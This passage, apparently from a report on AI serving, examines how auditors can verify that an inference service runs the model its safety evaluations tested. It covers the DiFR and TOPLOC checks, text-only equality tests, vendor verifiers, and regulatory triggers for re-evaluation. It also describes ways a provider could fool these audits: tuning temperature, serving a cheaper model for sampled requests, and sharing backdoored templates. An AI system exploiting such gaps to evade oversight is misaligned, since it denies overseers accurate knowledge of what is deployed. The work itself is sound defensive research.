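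Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They say that variation in a model's answers should reflect the model's uncertainty, not uncontrolled noise. Repeatable arithmetic with varied seeds achieves this. Joshi and colleagues would rather aim for stable overall distributions, or for replies with a stable meaning, than for identical bits. A stable distribution is enough for estimating a refusal rate, but identical bits are more useful for investigating an incident or checking a specific answer.

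In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 100 times without changing the seed would get 100 copies of one reply and might mistake them for 100 independent tests.

### Replaying an answer with DiFR

Few services run in a repeatable mode, and an outside auditor may not have the same GPUs as the provider. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates ordinary rounding differences. Its main version works as follows:

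1. The provider and the auditor agree on the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider generates replies as usual, using the seeded noise described above.
3. The auditor feeds each prompt and its finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. The model can process all the tokens in one pass, as in prefill, which is often three to five times faster per token than generating them.
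4. At every position, the auditor adds the same noise to the trusted copy's logits and finds the token with the highest score. The divergence is that score minus the score of the token the provider returned.
5. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. Honest runs on different hardware determine the threshold.

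For example, the trusted copy might give "Sorry" a logit of 5.0 and "Sure" a logit of 3.0. At a temperature of 1, adding noise of 0.2 and 0.9 gives them scores of 5.2 and 3.9. The divergence is zero if the provider returned "Sorry". If it returned "Sure", the divergence is 1.3, much more than rounding would normally cause.

The seed makes this check strict, because an honest provider using it produces the same token as the auditor more than 98% of the time. Without the seed, either word could be a legitimate random choice.

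Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts and introduced various faults. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest case because its results varied most between honest GPU set-ups. The table shows how well the method identified faults in this model when the threshold allowed for two types of GPU. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The calculation considers only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest samples.

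| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor can detect 4-bit weights from one or two ordinary replies, but needs thousands of tokens to detect a quantized cache. Small faults need more evidence because they leave most tokens unchanged. The method missed the temperature error in this test, but detected it within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware and engine as the provider. It also detected every fault in Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens, even with mixed hardware.

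Averaging can hide rare faults. The researchers simulated a bug that made the sampler choose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. The average divergence didn't reveal the bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor should therefore calculate several scores from the same data.

A simpler check, the cross-entropy test, measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average under the trusted copy. It doesn't need the seed, but a dishonest provider can fool it by adjusting the temperature. A 4-bit Llama model served at a temperature of 0.89 matched the original's average at 1.0, and the test did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the quantization.

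### An audit of five providers

At temperature zero there is no random noise, so an auditor can use DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the results with their own runs of the model in BF16, FP8 and 4-bit formats.

Groq's divergence was close to that of the BF16 model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the FP8 model, consistent with the precision each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different standing instruction, which probably explains much of the gap. A high divergence score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not that it is worse or dishonest.

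The choice of reference also matters. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM produced about as much divergence as quantizing the cache. The researchers judged this too large to count as harmless noise and excluded those runs when setting the threshold for the main results, but another auditor could reasonably include them.

Greedy checks also leave a loophole, because a dishonest provider could run the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests. To check normal traffic, the auditor needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common sampling method. They did not test their checking method on services that use a small draft model to speed up generation, where it would need further records from the provider.

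### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

An auditor can detect faults with far fewer tokens if the provider also sends some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether its activations match the record. *DiFR* includes a similar method that compresses each token's activations into a few numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between activation vectors.

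With this compressed version, Karvonen and colleagues could identify 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly from two tokens, and a quantized cache from 16 tokens. When the provider and auditor had different GPUs, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach a detection value of 0.999 for the quantized cache, while the compressed version needed about 7.

Auditors can't use fingerprints to verify how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and send genuine fingerprints. This wouldn't save the provider money, because it would still have to run the full model, but an attacker could use it to change what users read. Auditors who worry about tampering should combine fingerprints with a check of the sampling.

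Zero-knowledge proofs would give stronger evidence, since they prove mathematically that the provider did the stated computation, but they are far too slow at present. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Tests that use only the text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024 for services that reveal nothing but their replies. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the auditor collects many replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted source, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. One measure of the difference is

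D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

where S is the average similarity between two replies, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. If replies from the same source agree at 60% of positions but replies from different sources agree at only 50%, D is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If the two distributions are identical, D should be close to zero.

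The test needs no weights, seeds or logits. In principle, a customer could use it to compare a closed model on two cloud platforms, which DiFR can't do without the weights. But it needs many replies, and it can't identify which individual reply is wrong.

A later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, uses a local copy of the model to produce about 100 replies to each prompt and ranks the service's reply against them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test's developers found that it couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization, while DiFR can detect it within a few thousand tokens. A provider might also be able to adjust a different model until its overall statistics resemble those of the expected model, as in the temperature trick.

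### Checks by the model's developer

Companies that serve an open-weight model badly can hurt its developer's reputation. Moonshot AI began publishing tests because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a provider, then compares the tool calls and the recorded reason each reply stopped with results from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version that anyone can run. Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2025 some providers matched Moonshot's tool-calling behaviour only 61% to 72% of the time.

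Moonshot AI introduced a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with the release of Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores from its own service: 98.4% on AIME 2025 (averaged over 32 attempts), 91.0% on a test of reading text in images, and 78.8% on a test of reasoning about images. The AIME test allows up to 98,304 tokens per reply, so it should also reveal when providers cut long reasoning short.

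These tests are easy to run and catch faults in templates and parsers that a test of the arithmetic alone could miss. But none of the three benchmarks measures refusals, and a provider could recognise the public prompts and handle them specially. Agreement with Moonshot's service also doesn't prove correct behaviour, because that service blocks the model's calls to unavailable tools.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
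|---|---|---|
| DiFR at temperature zero | Weights and replies | Faults that occur only with random sampling |
| DiFR with a shared seed | Weights, replies, seeds and the sampling method | Small faults, if there are few tokens or the hardware differs |
| TOPLOC and similar fingerprints | Weights, replies and activations from the provider | Tampering with the choice of tokens |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from the service and a trusted source | Small changes and imitation of the overall statistics |
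| Rank-based test | Replies and a local copy that gives logits | 8-bit quantization |
| K2 Vendor Verifier | Replies, tool calls and Moonshot's reference results | Behaviour that its fixed prompts don't test |

### Rare and targeted changes

All these checks work best on faults that affect most replies. If an intruder alters one reply in 10,000, a random audit of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including an altered one. Raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 replies, or 9 million tokens at 300 tokens each. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generation costs a few dollars per million tokens, so many services could afford such an audit. Getting access to the right replies is harder. An outside auditor normally sees only answers to its own requests, so it would miss an attack aimed at a particular customer or triggered by an unusual phrase. To catch such attacks, someone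 has to sample real traffic after the provider has committed to its answers, which raises privacy problems.

Even when the sample includes an altered reply, a single unexpected token doesn't prove tampering. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 4 tokens in 10,000 fell outside the set that the auditor's copy of the model allowed under its top-k and top-p settings. If these tokens were spread evenly, about one honest reply in nine would contain one.

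Comparing outputs against a trusted copy can also miss a backdoor if the provider and the auditor use the same backdoored template or weights, because their answers will agree. The auditor should get these files from an independent source and format the prompts separately. If the provider had secretly added an instruction, the answers would then probably differ.

Repeatable inference would make checks of individual replies much stronger. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor with the same hardware and a batch-invariant engine can rerun a request and require an exact match. A single different token would show that something had changed, so the auditor would not need a threshold or thousands of tokens. The provider would have to record the full prompt, the seed and the exact software and hardware for each request. Attestation could help confirm that those records are accurate.

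## Connecting safety evaluations to the served system

An auditor who replays requests can check whether a service matches a trusted copy of its model. But outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether the service also matches the system the developer tested for safety.

### Tracing a safety result to a service

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It applies a test that it calls a chain of custody, after the legal term for a complete record of who has handled a piece of evidence. To pass, a company must publish three things:

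- a versioned name for the exact system it evaluated
- a version identifier that customers can see when they use the service
- an explanation of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one covers

None of the 13 companies passed. Some may keep these records privately, since the audit covered only public documents.

The paper also reports four small experiments. They covered replies that steer a user towards something safer without refusing, different services offering DeepSeek V3, different languages within one service, and one set of repeatable tests over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the experiments couldn't identify the cause. The language result is weak evidence about serving software because a model can treat two languages differently on a single execution path.

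Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give more detail on nine developers that sell access to their models.

| What the developer provides | Developers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the version that each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version used in the safety evaluation | 1 |
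| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score.

Even extensive documentation can fail to link safety results to the system customers use. OpenAI published a 40-page safety document for GPT-5 with results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI did not specify which dated version produced the results.

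Anthropic came closest to fully connecting its evaluations to the system it serves. It stated that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can request by name. However, some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the released system. Customers also have to trust that when they request the model by name, they get the same weights, standing instructions and filters that Anthropic tested.

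Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosting companies. Only Together AI disclosed the number format of each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later request the version they tested. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Even so, Together AI and Replicate show that more disclosure is practical.

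Contracts can also discourage outside checks. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or the use of their service to build competing products. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five use broader wording that might not apply to a safety test, though a cautious researcher might still decide not to run one.

### One name, several systems

A safety result is useful later only if the model's name still refers to the same system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines this condition formally. Let r(i, c) be the configuration that a customer reaches with the name i in context c, such as a date or region. The name is stable if r(i, c) is the same in every context that the safety claim is meant to cover.

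Researchers tested whether OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code returned with each reply, could confirm that a model name kept referring to the same system. OpenAI's documentation describes the code as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names, using the same prompt, seed and settings throughout. The four dated versions, which customers would expect to stay fixed, each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of the replies under any name.

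These figures don't show that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what alters the fingerprint, and a harmless hardware change might be enough. But an auditor can't use a code that changes this often to check whether the evaluated system is still running. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

*The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a case in which behaviour did differ. In June 2026, its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview both directly through Google and through the router OpenRouter. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model complied with 12% of requests sent directly and 57% sent through OpenRouter. The author later compared two routes within OpenRouter, which also behaved very differently even though both reported the same dated version.

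The gap persisted when 20 of the prompts were repeated five times, which rules out chance. The author argues that this also rules out quantization and other numerical differences, but an effect of quantization would persist too. A hidden instruction or policy is still the more likely cause, because about a tenth of one route's refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's prompt, and none of the other route's did.

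Under a simpler measure of compliance, the rate through OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, with no change in the reported version. That fall is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The compliance rates don't represent ordinary use, because the prompts told the model to be as helpful as possible. The experiment covered only one model and one router, so it shows that a large gap can occur but not how common such gaps are.

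### What researchers record

Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines can record the whole configuration, but many don't. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. An AI classifier identified 9,018 in which the researchers had run such a model locally.

Of these papers, 6,761 linked to code or a project page. Of the other 2,257, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine. Pape and colleagues also inspected the papers' GitHub repositories. Of the 5,638 that contained source code, 3,860 (68%) had a file describing the software environment.

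An environment file doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the work, since it may list packages without their versions. Some papers whose code lacks such a file may name the engine in the text, but the survey reports this only for papers without usable code, so it doesn't give an overall rate of engine reporting. The survey also covers language model research in general, and safety evaluations may document their software better or worse.

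Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the number format, the hardware, the sampling settings and how they applied the chat template. For a commercial service, researchers should give the date and any version codes, and repeat important tests. For a router, they should also record which provider answered each request. Publishing the score for each question, as well as the average, lets others make paired comparisons.

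### Testing the configuration that users get

A developer can connect a safety evaluation result to a service most directly by testing the service under a realistic load. Because the service keeps changing, the developer also needs a rule for deciding when an old result still applies.

Wu and Xu propose a "kernel contract", which compares a new execution path with an approved one. The operator divides traffic into slices, such as medical questions or long prompts, and sets limits for each slice. A hard limit must always hold, but a stated share of inputs may exceed a soft limit. Each limit has a severity level. A level 1 violation goes into a log. A level 2 violation blocks the new path or sends the affected slice to a more precise path, and a level 3 violation returns all traffic to the approved path.

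The clause below is an illustration with invented numbers, not one that Wu and Xu tested.

| Part of the clause | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Slice | 2,000 harmful requests |
| Measurement | Fall in the refusal rate compared with the approved path, plus an allowance for chance |
| Limit | 1 percentage point |
| Severity | Level 3 |
| Action | Keep the approved path |

Suppose 24 requests change from refusal to compliance on the new path and 16 change from compliance to refusal. Then

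fall = (24 − 16) / 2,000 = 0.4 percentage points

standard error ≈ √(24 + 16) / 2,000 ≈ 0.32 percentage points

fall with allowance = 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.32 ≈ 0.92 percentage points

The new path passes. With the factor 1.645, a path with a true fall of 1 point would pass only about 5% of the time. With 500 requests and the same proportions, the last figure would be about 1.4 points and the path would fail, because the test would be too small to rule out a fall of 1 point.

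*RADE* (2026) suggests a simpler measure, similar to Vitale's flip rate, that counts every request whose type of outcome changes. Here, 40 of the 2,000 requests change, or 2%. *RADE* treats these changes as cases to inspect rather than proof of a fault. It also recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The measure can't detect a worse answer if the type of outcome stays the same, so the operator also has to score the content.

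Under Wu and Xu's proposal, a new path goes through four stages:

1. **Offline check:** the operator compares the two paths on a fixed set of prompts, slice by slice.
2. **Shadow traffic:** the new path receives copies of live requests, but users never see its answers. This tests it with real batch sizes and prompt lengths.
3. **Canary release:** the new path answers a small share of real requests. The operator reruns a sample of them on the approved path and rolls back if the results exceed a limit.
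4. **Full release:** the new path takes all the traffic, and the operator keeps checking samples.

During the last two stages, a health score summarises the results:

health = 1 − largest value of (measurement / limit)

In the example, the refusal measurement is 0.92 of its limit, so the health score can be at most 0.08. The operator sets a minimum score for normal service and a lower threshold below which service returns to the approved path. When the score is between the two, flagged slices go to the more precise path. At each release, the operator records hashes of the weights, the serving software and the contract, which helps engineers trace later faults.

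Wu and Xu applied a contract to their recorded results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One clause allowed at most 15% of the prompts in any slice to have token probabilities that differed by more than about 5% on average. The three ordinary BF16 paths exceeded the 5% level on 9% to 11% of all prompts, so they would have passed a check of the overall figure. On the 62 prompts with the smallest margins, they exceeded it on 27% to 34%, so under the contract flagged slices went to a more precise path. vLLM in FP16 was approved, and FP8 weights were rejected.

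This test covered only the offline check, on the first token of each reply, and did not measure refusals. Both paths also received identical tokens, so the contract could not have detected a wrong chat template. An operator would need to add clauses requiring tests that send ordinary messages through the whole service. Staged release can miss faults too. Anthropic was already using canary releases in 2025 when serving bugs affected its users for weeks.

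### When rules require a new evaluation

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

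A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". This can happen when the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have changed materially or are expected to, for example because of more training, new tools or an "increase in inference compute". It can also happen because of material changes in the model's use or its integration into AI systems, serious incidents, or developments that undermine earlier evaluations.

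If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the report, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the rule as requiring this assessment before a new release or a significant update. A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

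None of these triggers mentions number formats, inference engines, kernels or chat templates, but according to the chapter's introduction, other software and the computing resources used for inference can affect safeguards. Companies must also monitor their models within their own products. If the Code is read in light of its purpose, as it calls for, a large drop in refusals of harmful requests after quantization would surely count as a material change in behaviour.

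The company may have to test the new version to learn that it behaves differently. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring lighter evaluations at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. Its examples include elapsed time, user access and inference compute, but not engine upgrades or changes of precision, which a company could add.

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system. Abraham and Bucknall note that rules rarely tie such terms to clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold, based on computing power, for when modifying a model counts as substantial, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Changing the inference engine involves no training, so this threshold is of little use for serving software.

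Companies' own documents have a similar gap. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied describe substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but an engine upgrade usually isn't a major release.

Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material change" with three kinds of trigger. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full evaluation. A smaller measured shift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Companies would have to disclose a change to certain components even if no test had shown an effect. The list of components includes system prompts, routing, filters and tokenizers, but adding engines, kernels and number formats would cover more of the inference stack. The numerical thresholds have yet to be set, and companies could learn to do well on the chosen tests while behaviour changed in ways the tests don't measure.

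### Whether people overlook this layer

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argue that auditors mostly test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. They say this neglects the parts in between, such as quantization, system prompts and safety filters. Testing the finished application can reveal a harmful change, but the auditor may not learn which part caused it or which company should fix it.

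The missing links in public documents support their argument, but people are working on the problem. Engineers have built repeatable inference modes and methods for checking outputs, Moonshot AI tests other companies' versions of its models, and Anthropic decided in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

OpenAI reports that many of its safety evaluations use prompts from production traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes its attempt to simulate a new model's deployment as realistically as possible. Its reasons include unrepresentative prompts and models that recognise tests. This work makes the input x in F(θ, K, x) more realistic. It may not test the right execution path K, because the developer can run the same prompts on a research server instead of the production system.

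Batching changed about one safety label in 600 in Kadadekar's hand-checked results, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds became significantly more harmful. Small average effects like these are a good reason not to repeat a full evaluation whenever the batch size changes. They do not justify skipping tests after a change of template, parser or 4-bit format, because such changes have sometimes had very large effects that a general quality score did not reveal. The serving layer gets much less attention in safety reports and rules than it does from engineers.

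### The cost of retesting

An automated refusal test is cheap. At 300 tokens per reply, the 2,000 requests in the illustrative clause produce 600,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimated a cost of a few dollars per million tokens, so generating the replies would cost a few dollars at most, plus the cost of scoring them. A service with three kinds of chip, two number formats and five ranges of batch size has 30 execution paths, and testing all of them would cost less than about $100. If a reasoning model wrote 10,000 tokens per reply, generating the replies would cost about 33 times as much.

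False alarms may be a bigger burden. If a new path has no real effect but 40 labels change at random, it would still fail the illustrative clause about 8% of the time. If 30 such paths were tested and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. Repeating a failed test on new requests would help, since a harmless path would fail both tests less than 1% of the time.

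Tests that need human experts are much harder to repeat. A practical compromise is to run a quick paired test after every change to the serving software, and to repeat the expert evaluations only if that test fails or the change is large. The quick test should include ordinary tasks and tool calls as well as harmful requests, because an agent whose parser discards every tool call would look safe if it were tested only on harmful requests.

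Requiring a full safety evaluation before every software update can delay urgent security fixes. When LMCache's developers fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on a server, such a rule would have left operators exposed for longer. For urgent fixes, an operator could run the quick test first, install the update and complete the other tests afterwards.
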